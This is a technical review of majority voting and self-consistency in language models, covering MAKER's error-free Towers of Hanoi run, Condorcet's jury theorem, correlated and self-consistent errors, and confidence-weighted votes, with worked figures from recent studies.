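In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied a stopping rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the test allowed no mistakes.

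Their system, MAKER, used a separate model call for each vote on a move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a general strategy for the puzzle, so every move became a small single-answer question. The system sampled until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each sample is correct with probability p, and all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

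1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the model is wrong once in a thousand moves. With a lead of two votes, a wrong move wins about once in a million, which leaves only about a 35 percent chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. With a lead of three, a wrong move wins about once in a billion, and the chance rises to 99.9 percent. In general, a success rate of t over s steps requires the smallest whole number k for which

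k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

A model that is wrong on one move in ten would need a lead of eight votes for a 95 percent chance of success. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that doesn't reason at length, with k set to three. They sampled the first response at a temperature of 0 and the rest at 0.1, far below the usual range. The system made every move correctly. Nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, though one move took 18 rounds.

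The experiment also gives a reason to discard badly formatted responses instead of repairing them. When Meyerson and colleagues used a parser that corrected common formatting mistakes, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. A strict parser that rejected malformed responses reduced these double errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly a tenth of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones, and the system discarded any above 750. A limit like this suits short, routine steps, because a long response to a difficult problem may only mean that the problem needs a lot of work.

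MAKER depended on the correct move being the most likely answer at every step, which the strategy in the prompt made plausible. Voting would not have found a strategy that the model could not work out itself.

### Dividing a budget among questions

A user with many questions and a fixed total number of samples can move samples from easy questions to hard ones. Feng and colleagues calculated the best division for someone who knew every question's margin m in advance. Above a cutoff λ, a question should get

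x_m = ln(m/λ) / m

samples, and below the cutoff it should get none. Difficult questions generally receive more samples than easy ones, but the most evenly split questions are too expensive to settle. Under this division, the error over a typical test falls in proportion to 1/x instead of 1/√x, where x is the average number of samples per question.

Since nobody knows the margins in advance, Feng and colleagues designed Blend-ASC, which estimates them during sampling. It gives each new sample to the question whose leading answer looks least secure. It relies mainly on Adaptive-Consistency's measure of this at first, then gradually shifts to the stricter PPR-1v1. To keep a few questions from using up the budget, it excludes any that already have more than 16 times the average number of samples.

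At a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC matched a vote with 64 samples per question while using 6.8 times fewer samples on average. With Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it needed 11 samples per question on GSM8K and 26 on GPQA-Diamond. At a temperature of 1.0, it used 3.1 times fewer samples on average.

These savings were measured in simulated votes that drew on 100 stored responses per question, using only questions on which the model's most likely answer was correct. Selecting those questions requires the answer key. In ordinary use, Blend-ASC would also draw samples on questions where the most likely answer is wrong, and making that answer's lead more secure does not improve the result.

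### What voting adds for recent models

Voting still helps when a model is wrong fairly often but not consistently. Komiyama and colleagues drew five responses per question from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025. A randomly chosen response was right 76.3 percent of the time, and the majority answer 85.4 percent. Always picking the correct answer when it was among the five would have scored 91.0 percent, so voting closed about 60 percent of the gap between random and perfect selection. Voting also did better than a language model asked to compare the responses, which scored at most 82.9 percent, and three models trained to rate responses, which scored about 80 percent.

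Models that already answer nearly everything correctly have less to gain. Loo found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500 rose from 98 percent with one response to 99.2 with three and 99.6 with fifteen. With 20 samples, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a test of questions that combine facts from several documents. That is one extra correct answer out of 250 questions. Loo had a second model choose the most consistent response instead of counting answers, so the results don't measure plain voting exactly.

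Althoubi compared eight open models on MATH-500 with one sample and with a vote over eight. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors, both for the models that reasoned at length and for the others. The reasoning models gained 1.1 points and the others 3.5, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct. On the four other tests, voting removed 16 percent of the reasoning models' errors and 9 percent of the others'.

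Increasing the number of samples from moderate to large usually adds little accuracy. *OptScale* (2025) reports votes with 8 and 64 samples, the larger vote using about eight times as many tokens. With the larger vote, the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 95.2 to 95.4 percent on MATH-500 but fell by one question on AIME 2025, from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller reasoning model, scored the same with both votes on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, but rose from 85.0 to 92.5 percent on AMC 2023, an easier competition.

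Mehta's study from January 2026 tested four commercially available models on 100 problems from GSM8K. The results differ widely between models.

| Model | 1 sample (%) | 5 samples (%) | 20 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5's decline was well within the range of chance, so it doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that voting harms the model because it "overthinks" easy problems. A score of 74.3 percent is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, so some results were probably missing.

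The single-sample scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, reaches about 94 percent on GSM8K with adaptive voting. Some of the errors Mehta counted may have been responses cut off at 1,024 tokens, or answers that the parser misread. Voting can correct such failures when they affect only a few samples, so part of GPT-5.2's gain may have come from more reliable extraction rather than better reasoning. The study shows why users should test voting on their own model and inspect the extracted answers, but it is weak evidence about which models benefit.

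Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Ma and Zhang gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models and took a vote over 16 samples. The majority answer was correct 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one of the 16 samples was correct 87.7 percent of the time. They then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the new responses agreed on a different one. This rule never changed an answer when it required seven of the eight to agree, and rarely did when it required five or six.

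A better way to choose among the existing samples could recover some of the lost answers. Marina and colleagues trained a small ranking program on questions with known answers. It ranks answers by how often they appear, how close they are in meaning to the other answers, and how similar the reasoning behind them is across samples. On PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure subjects, the program did better with 18 samples from Llama 3.1 8B than an ordinary vote did with 99. On MATH-500 it had no clear advantage.

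Even a perfect selector can only choose an answer the model has produced. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the correct answer was among the 16 samples in only 43 percent of the cases where the vote was wrong.

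## What each kind of vote assumes about errors

Long before anyone took a vote among a language model's answers, mathematicians had worked out the conditions under which a majority can be trusted. Their results apply to votes among samples from one model and votes among separately trained models, but the two kinds of vote meet those conditions in different ways.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury that decides by majority vote between two verdicts, one of which is correct. He assumed that every juror has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the votes are independent, meaning that whether one juror is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these conditions, a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct verdict (counting only odd numbers of jurors, to avoid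 ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the jury grows.

For n jurors, the chance of a correct majority is

P_n = Σ_{h > n/2} C(n, h) p^h (1 − p)^(n−h)

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h jurors out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly h of them are right. With eleven jurors who are each right 60 percent of the time, the terms for six to eleven correct votes are 0.221, 0.236, 0.177, 0.089, 0.027 and 0.004, so the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give 93 percent for 51 such jurors and 98 percent for 101.

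If voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, calculated the majority's accuracy when each voter's accuracy is just above or just below one half. When each voter is right 51 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 1,005 is right 74 percent of the time, and in a group of 10,005 it is right 98 percent of the time. When each voter is right 49 percent of the time, those figures fall to 26 and 2 percent.

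Jurors who meet all of Condorcet's conditions will still disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time. Their majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two of them dissent in about 61 percent of votes. If both verdicts were equally plausible beforehand, the odds that the winning side is right depend only on its lead of d votes:

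odds = (p / (1 − p))^d

At an accuracy of 70 percent, an 8–6 vote and a 2–0 vote both give odds of about 5.4 to 1 that the majority is right, or a probability of 84.5 percent. But the formula requires the accuracy on the specific question, which someone who doesn't know the answer seldom knows. A model's average test score is no substitute, because its accuracy can be far higher on one question than on the next.

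### Many possible answers

Most questions with one correct answer have more than two possible answers, so voters don't need to be right more than half the time. List and Goodin proved that it is enough for independent voters to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. In one of their examples, each voter picks the correct answer with probability 35 percent, one wrong answer with 20 percent, and three others with 15 percent each. The correct answer wins outright 51 percent of the time with 11 voters, 88 percent with 51 voters, and 97 percent with 101 voters.

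A vote needs many more voters when a wrong answer is nearly as popular as the correct one, just as sampling needs many more samples when the margin is small. If each voter has a 40 percent chance of picking the correct option and 35 and 25 percent chances of picking the two wrong ones, the correct option wins without a tie only 41 percent of the time with eleven voters. Raising that to 96.5 percent takes about a thousand voters.

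The proof uses the law of large numbers: as votes accumulate, each answer's share of them approaches its probability. That holds whether the leading answer is right or wrong. If p(a) is the probability that a sample from a language model ends in answer a, a vote over more and more samples converges on

argmax_a p(a)

which is the model's most likely answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) derives this for language models, and Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, describe voting as a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most likely answer.

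Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question in 40 percent of samples and each of six wrong answers in 10 percent. With enough samples, the correct answer is practically certain to win the vote. Now suppose the correct answer still gets 40 percent, but one wrong answer gets 50 percent and a few others share the remaining 10. A single sample is as likely to be right as before, but a vote over many samples is almost certain to be wrong. The correct answer would still win about one time in seven with 100 samples, but less than one time in a thousand with 1,000.

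Reasoning at length seems to move models towards a single dominant error. Althoubi kept each model's weights fixed and switched only its reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when the model reasoned. Reasoning also reduced by a factor of 2.7 the number of questions on which the variety of answers could decide the vote, so the overall harm was smaller than the increase in matching wrong answers alone would suggest.

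Li and Long found dominant errors, where wrong answers outvoted correct ones, on more than a quarter of MATH-500 problems for both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That figure depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt and the parser, so better answer extraction might lower it.

The result also depends on whether people vote on a whole set of answers or on each question separately. Bradley and Thompson imagine five separate yes-or-no questions, with voters who are right 51 percent of the time on each. Only about 3.5 percent of voters get all five right, so a majority would reject the correct set of answers if they voted on it as a whole. If 10,005 voters decide the questions one at a time, the group gets all five right 89 percent of the time. MAKER gained from the same effect by voting on each move of its puzzle, since hardly any sample would have contained a complete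 correct solution.

### Why independence is not the weak point

In a vote on a single question, samples from the same model are independent. Once the question, the weights and the settings are fixed, the software draws each sample with fresh random numbers. If the first sample answers 40 to the bicycle question, the probability that the next one does so stays the same. The common objection that the jury theorem doesn't apply to self-consistency because the samples are not independent is therefore wrong for such a vote. Independence can fail if the prompt includes earlier responses or if the serving software reuses hidden state between requests, but those are faults in the procedure.

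The dependence appears when someone looks at many questions at once. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on half of a test's questions and 50 percent of the time on the other half. Overall, 30 percent of its samples are wrong. But if the first sample on a randomly chosen question is wrong, the question is probably one of the harder ones, and the second sample is wrong 43 percent of the time. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, expresses this as a correlation:

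ρ = Var(q) / (μ(1 − μ))

Here q is the model's accuracy on a question, which varies between questions, and μ is the average of q over the test. In the example, ρ is 0.19, even though the samples on any one question are independent.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, borrow a formula from survey research to work out what such correlated samples are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

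If ρ is 0.1, then n_eff, the equivalent number of independent samples, never exceeds ten. A thousand samples on one randomly chosen question therefore provide about as much information about a model's average accuracy as one sample on each of ten questions. This limits how well we can measure the average, but the vote on that one question can still settle. Bay and Yearick report near-zero dependence among samples on the same problem.

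Samples meet Condorcet's condition of independence but can fail his other condition, competence. Self-consistency assumes that the model's most likely answer is correct. Li and Long point out that testing this assumption requires questions with known answers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the same trade-off in juries, between independence and competence. Making jurors' votes independent requires holding fixed everything that influences all of them, such as the evidence in the case. But in some cases the evidence is misleading, and most jurors will be wrong. Fixing a model's weights and the question is an extreme version of this. It makes the samples fully independent, but the weights may still lead to the wrong answer on that question.

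### Three layers of randomness

A wrong answer can come from three levels. The model may have sampled an unlucky reasoning path. The training run may have produced a model that usually gives the wrong answer, when a different training seed would have produced one that usually gives the right answer. Or the cause may be something every run shares, such as the training data, the training method or the wording of the question.

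Separately trained models are independent in the same limited sense as samples. Each run uses fresh random numbers, so once the data, the method and the question are fixed, one run's result doesn't affect another's. But anything the models share can still mislead all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) illustrate this with a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers can't communicate, but they all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will be wrong, and hiring more won't help.

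To calculate the effect of each layer, suppose a question has two possible answers and a developer repeats the training with many different seeds. Suppose also that 60 percent of the resulting models favour the right answer and 40 percent the wrong one, and that each model gives its favoured answer in 80 percent of samples.

One sample from one randomly chosen model is right with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Taking many samples from that model reveals its most common answer, which is right with probability 0.60. Self-consistency has then removed the randomness from sampling, and the remaining 40 percent chance of error depends on which training run the user got.

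If eleven models each take the majority answer from their own runs and then vote, they are like Condorcet's eleven jurors, and the result is right about 75 percent of the time. When only 40 percent of runs give the right answer, every step that helped before lowers accuracy.

| Procedure | Right if 60% of runs favour the right answer | Right if 40% of runs do |
|---|---|---|
| One sample from one model | 56% | 44% |
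| Many samples from one model | 60% | 40% |
| One sample from each of 11 models | 66% | 34% |
| Vote among the majority answers of 11 models | 75% | 25% |

A majority vote over eleven samples from a single model would be right just under 60 percent of the time in the favourable case, against 66 percent for a vote over one sample from each of eleven models. Samples from one model share the same most likely answer, so two of them are both wrong 28 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for two samples from different models.

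As the number of models grows, the vote's chance of being right approaches 100 percent in the favourable case and zero in the unfavourable one. Voting across training runs therefore assumes that more runs favour the correct answer than any other, which can be less than half of them when a question has many possible answers. If 40 percent of runs favour the right answer, it wins when the rest scatter over several wrong answers but loses when 50 percent favour the same wrong one. If every run favours the same answer, right or wrong, training more models adds nothing to one model's vote. Only measurement can show how often training runs disagree.

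Models of different sizes or from different developers also usually differ in accuracy on a given question, while samples from one model all have the same accuracy, as Condorcet required. Suppose three models vote on two-answer questions. One is right 90 percent of the time, the other two are each right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right only 79 percent of the time, so the user would do better to ask the strongest model alone.

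The circumstances that voters share also limit how reliable any vote can become. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side. Developers can reduce what models share by changing the data or the method as well as the seed, but every model still answers the same question.

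### When the average hides harm

The calculations so far each cover one question. A test score averages over many questions, so voting can raise the score while making the answers to some of them much less likely to be correct.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.7 on 70 percent of a test's questions and 0.3 on the other 30 percent, where nearly all its errors on a given question are the same wrong answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table treats every question as having only two possible answers, one right and one wrong.

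| Samples per question | Questions at 0.7 | Questions at 0.3 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 67% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The score rises by 12 points, but a user with one of the harder questions goes from getting the right answer three times in ten to never getting it. The wrong answer also gets a large majority of the votes. A developer who looked only at the last column would see steady progress and miss the decline on harder questions.

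*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found this kind of split. The study used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether an AI agent's programming work met each item in a list of criteria. On about 80 percent of the items, the model was right in most of nine runs, and voting brought its accuracy close to 100 percent. On the other 20 percent, accuracy fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to 4.4 percent with five and zero with nine. The zero is true by definition, because the study sorted the items by whether most of the same nine runs were right. The sizes of the two groups are more informative, because they show that a single model's most common answer was wrong on about one item in five.

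The whole score can fall too. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on high-school physics questions. Accuracy first rose with the number of votes and then declined. To explain it, they analysed a test with two possible answers per question, in which a fraction α of the questions have accuracy p₁, above one half, and the rest have accuracy p₂, below it. When p₁ is further from one half than p₂, the easy questions settle quickly and stop contributing gains, while the hard ones continue to get worse. If accuracy rises at first, it peaks at roughly

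K* = 2 × ln[(α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

votes. Suppose that 60 percent of the questions have an accuracy of 0.9 and 40 percent have an accuracy of 0.45. The formula gives 4.9. One sample per question scores 72 percent, five score 76 percent, and a very large number score only 60 percent, because every question in the harder group is then wrong. The symmetrical test in the table above never declines, since its two groups settle at the same speed.

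Two models with the same average accuracy can gain very different amounts from voting. Liu compares two extremes. If a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly, a vote over three samples raises its score to 78.4 percent. If it always answers the same 70 percent of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. A developer who has some questions with known answers can tell these models apart by drawing two samples per question instead of one.

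Liu proves that, for questions with two possible answers, a vote over three samples beats a single sample on average if pairs of samples with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. In the model that is right 70 percent of the time on every question, those shares are 42 and 9 percent, so the rule guarantees a gain. In the all-or-nothing model, they are zero and 30 percent, so it gives no guarantee. A small set of test questions gives only estimates of these shares, so Liu adds a margin for sampling error. Even with that margin, the guarantee covers only the average, and voting may still lower accuracy on some questions.

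### The assumptions compared

The table assumes many samples or many models. "Shared causes" are the data, the training method and the question.

| Approach | Randomness it removes | What can still cause an error | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from one model | None | The sample, the training run and shared causes | This sample is correct |
| Self-consistency | The sample | The training run and shared causes | The model's most likely answer is correct |
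| One sample from each of many models with different training seeds | The sample and the training run | Shared causes | The correct answer is the most likely one when averaged over training runs |
| A vote among the majority answers of models with different training seeds | The sample and the training run | Shared causes | More training runs favour the correct answer than any one wrong answer |
| A vote among the majority answers of models that also differ in data or method | The sample, the training run and some effects of data and method | The question, and whatever data and methods the models still share | More of these models favour the correct answer than any one wrong answer, and weaker models don't outvote better ones |

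## Recognising when the majority answer is wrong

A model can reach the correct answer in some samples while a wrong answer gets the most votes. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) gave an early measurement of how often this happens. They drew 256 samples per problem on MATH from the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva, a family of Google models with extra training on mathematical text. At least one sample was correct on 84.5 percent of the problems, but the majority answer was correct on only 43.4 percent.

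Part of this gap is luck, because in 256 attempts a model sometimes reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read the solutions to problems on which the vote failed and only one sample was correct, and judged that about 30 percent of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning. After removing such cases, they estimated that the model had solved more than 68 percent of the problems at least once, which still leaves a gap of about 25 points. Luck matters even more on multiple-choice tests, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99 percent of the time.

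More votes would have closed little of the gap. Voting with 64 samples was already 97 percent as accurate as voting with many more, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising. On most of the problems that the vote still got wrong, the model's most likely answer was probably wrong.

### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the score

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond and compared, for each question, the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote over all 64. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B, but the overall score rose from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

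Both results can hold because voting can't lower accuracy on a question by more than the accuracy of a single sample. If the right answer appears in 20 percent of samples and a wrong one is more common, voting lowers accuracy on that question by at most 20 points. If the right answer appears in 55 percent of samples, voting can add 45 points. Suppose a test has six questions of the first kind and four of the second. One sample per question scores 34 percent on average, and a very large vote scores 40 percent, even though voting makes the right answer less likely on six of the ten questions. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

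The rates are also high partly because the two models do poorly on this test. A model whose most likely answer is usually wrong will show harm on most questions. Llama's single-sample score was barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The finding is solid for these models, since Bahuguna predicted a rate of at least a third before analysing 151 of the questions, then measured rates of 60.3 and 65.6 percent on them. But it gives no reason to expect the same rates from a model that answers most of the test correctly.

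### Three warning signs that failed

Someone with the answer key could choose the best number of samples for each question. Bahuguna estimated that this would add about 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's. Without the key, a user needs another sign that the vote is going wrong, and the most obvious is low agreement.

| Share of samples that gave the majority answer | Qwen2.5-7B: majority answer correct | Llama-3-8B: majority answer correct |
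|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50 percent | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 questions |
| 50 to 75 percent | 27.7% of 83 questions | 33.3% of 84 questions |
| 75 percent or more | 52.5% of 59 questions | 28.6% of 35 questions |

For Qwen, strong agreement meant roughly even odds that the answer was right. For Llama, it meant nothing at all.

Bahuguna also tried accepting the majority answer after eight samples if at least six agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. This rule's accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always using 64 samples, and it used about 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Like the stopping rules described earlier, it saved samples but could not detect a systematic error.

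The next sign was token entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Bahuguna averaged it over each response and found that it hardly predicted which questions voting would harm. The average mostly reflected how predictable the wording was, because responses had an average of 602 tokens and only one was the answer letter. Entropy at that token was about 0.17 lower than the average, but leaving the token out changed the average by only 0.0005.

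Bahuguna drew new samples from Qwen and looked only at the answer letter, comparing its probability with that of the next most likely option. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the typical odds in favour of the chosen letter were more than 700 million to one, probably because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

When all questions were pooled, these odds exceeded about 22,000 to one in 82.0 percent of correct samples and 76.2 percent of wrong ones. The difference disappeared among samples for the same question. The odds helped a little to tell easy questions from hard ones, but not to choose between conflicting answers to the same question, which is what voting requires.

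### Confident and unanimous errors

High agreement can mislead with larger models too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. Each participant drew 50 samples per question. Majority answers were more often correct when agreement was higher in every combination of model, prompt and test, but the relationship was weak to moderate (rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect ordering).

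GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models, but its agreement was one of the weakest signals that an answer was correct. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80 percent of its samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its samples agreed less often. On the same questions, its majority answer was wrong in 36 percent of the cases where at least 80 percent of its samples agreed.

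Two features of the study limit how widely the 48 percent figure applies. The prompts in that comparison did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and asking mini to reason lowered its error rate at high agreement from 39 to 28 percent. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions, on only 48 questions, and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than mini but no more accurate.

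In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 further samples have the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with one to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which a vote among the samples cannot correct, therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

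Tan and colleagues then tested methods for detecting errors. One of them, semantic entropy, groups samples by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign of error. They scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 50 percent is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 88 percent on errors that varied between samples and 46 percent on self-consistent ones. The drop follows almost by definition, because semantic entropy relies on variation and there is none when all samples agree.

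Scores for other methods fell less. A small classifier trained on the model's internal values scored 79 percent, down from 92. When Tan and colleagues added a classifier that used a second model's internal values for the same response, the score on self-consistent errors rose to 87 percent.

The benefit of a second model fits another of their findings. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger, so part of the difference may be that it knew more of the answers. Ding found more overlap on GPQA-Diamond. Out of 46 questions compared, there were 15 that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 missed, and the two models chose the same wrong option on ten of those. That is about twice as often as their usual choices of wrong options would predict. Ding's result isn't directly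 comparable with the 9.6 percent, because Ding counted only questions that both models had missed.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Tan and colleagues did not establish why some errors repeat reliably. Comparing a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't can't show whether reasoning is responsible, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi's study, mentioned earlier, avoids this problem by comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The study also included four other models. With eight samples for each of 1,171 questions from five tests, it collected 74,944 samples in all.

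The main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a question has n wrong samples, and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, that chance is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose eight samples answer the bicycle question. Two give the correct answer, 25; four give 40; and two give 45. Only the wrong samples count, so n is 6 and C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or about 0.47. If all six wrong samples had said 40, C would be 1, and if they had given six different answers, it would be 0. Althoubi averaged C over all questions with at least two wrong samples.

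| Test | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If reasoning had no effect and these ten comparisons were independent, all ten would show an increase only about one time in a thousand. They aren't fully independent, because the same two models answer the same questions throughout. Only six of the ten increases are statistically clear on their own, and the consistent direction across all ten is stronger evidence than the individual results.

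This comparison may be flawed because a model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the questions it still gets wrong may be unusually misleading. Althoubi checked this by keeping only questions with at least two wrong samples in both modes. One comparison then had too few questions to use, but the other nine still showed an increase of nearly the same size.

However, reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which a vote could fail. The share of questions with fewer than half of the usable samples correct fell in every comparison, on average from 36.9 percent with reasoning off to 13.6 percent with it on. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 79.8 to 17.0 percent on AIME, but only from 47.0 to 33.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond. It is therefore better to leave reasoning on, but voting is likely to correct few of the errors that remain. When some but fewer than half of the samples were right, the vote still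 found the correct answer 9.8 percent of the time for models that reasoned and 14.4 percent for those that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agreement also became a slightly worse guide to correctness when reasoning was turned on. On the four tests other than MATH-500, a correct answer from Qwen3-8B had more agreement than a wrong one 87 percent of the time with reasoning off, and about 80 percent with it on. Althoubi proposes that reasoning explains why agreement failed to flag wrong answers in Bahuguna's study. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two models in that study had no reasoning mode.

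### Weighting votes by confidence

A weighted vote counts some samples more than others, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with response probabilities. If six samples give the wrong answer, 40, and two give the correct answer, 25, the correct samples need more than three times the average weight of the wrong ones to win. Weighting can therefore correct a systematic error only if it gives right answers much more weight than wrong answers to the same question.

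*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) reports that weighting by the model's own confidence beat plain voting across a range of models and tests, and reduced computing costs by more than 40 percent on average. Althoubi put the idea to a broad test with eight samples per question. Six of the weighting methods used one signal each:

- a classifier trained on the model's internal values
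- token entropy
- the probability of the answer
- the length of the response
- agreement among the samples
- the number of hedging words, such as "maybe"

A seventh method combined the other six. Applying the seven methods to eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode separately) on five tests gives 280 comparisons with a plain vote.

No weighted vote was significantly better than the plain vote once Althoubi corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, five passed the 5 percent threshold, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time, so there may be a small benefit. The average gain was 0.15 points on the 500 MATH-500 problems and 0.61 points on the 90 AIME problems.

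In the combined method, a more probable answer token counted in favour of an answer from Qwen3-8B when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. Signal weights tuned in one mode could therefore make results worse in the other.

Althoubi's result doesn't rule out every form of weighting. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses how a model's confidence changes during a response, which was not among the signals above. It reports an average improvement of 5.4 percent over plain voting, with larger gains on AIME 2025. How a confidence score is used also matters. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one score reached 79.63 percent accuracy when used to weight votes, but only 73.85 percent when used to pick the single most certain of the same 256 responses.

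*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gets its weights by further sampling. The program cuts off a finished response partway, lets the model complete it again, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. Suppose the correct answer is 25, but 60 percent of samples answer 40 and only 40 percent answer 25. Suppose also that half of the responses that reached 40 do so again, compared with 90 percent of those that reached 25. In a simplified version that counts only repeated answers, 40 gets 30 percent and 25 gets 36 percent, so the correct answer wins.

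The paper proves that when there are two possible answers, its full method can recover the correct one in this way if that answer comes back more reliably. Bahuguna cites measurements on reasoning models in which correct responses repeated their answer more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test. This signal is therefore more promising than the odds at the answer letter. But it can't help with a self-consistent error, because every continuation is likely to return to the same wrong answer.

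### Checks that need known answers

The most informative check is to have a person establish the correct answers to a random sample of the questions the system will face, without seeing the model's answers. The user then records how often the majority answer is wrong, both overall and when agreement is high. It also helps to read the responses behind a few confident errors, because a parser that misreads the same format every time looks just like a systematic error by the model.

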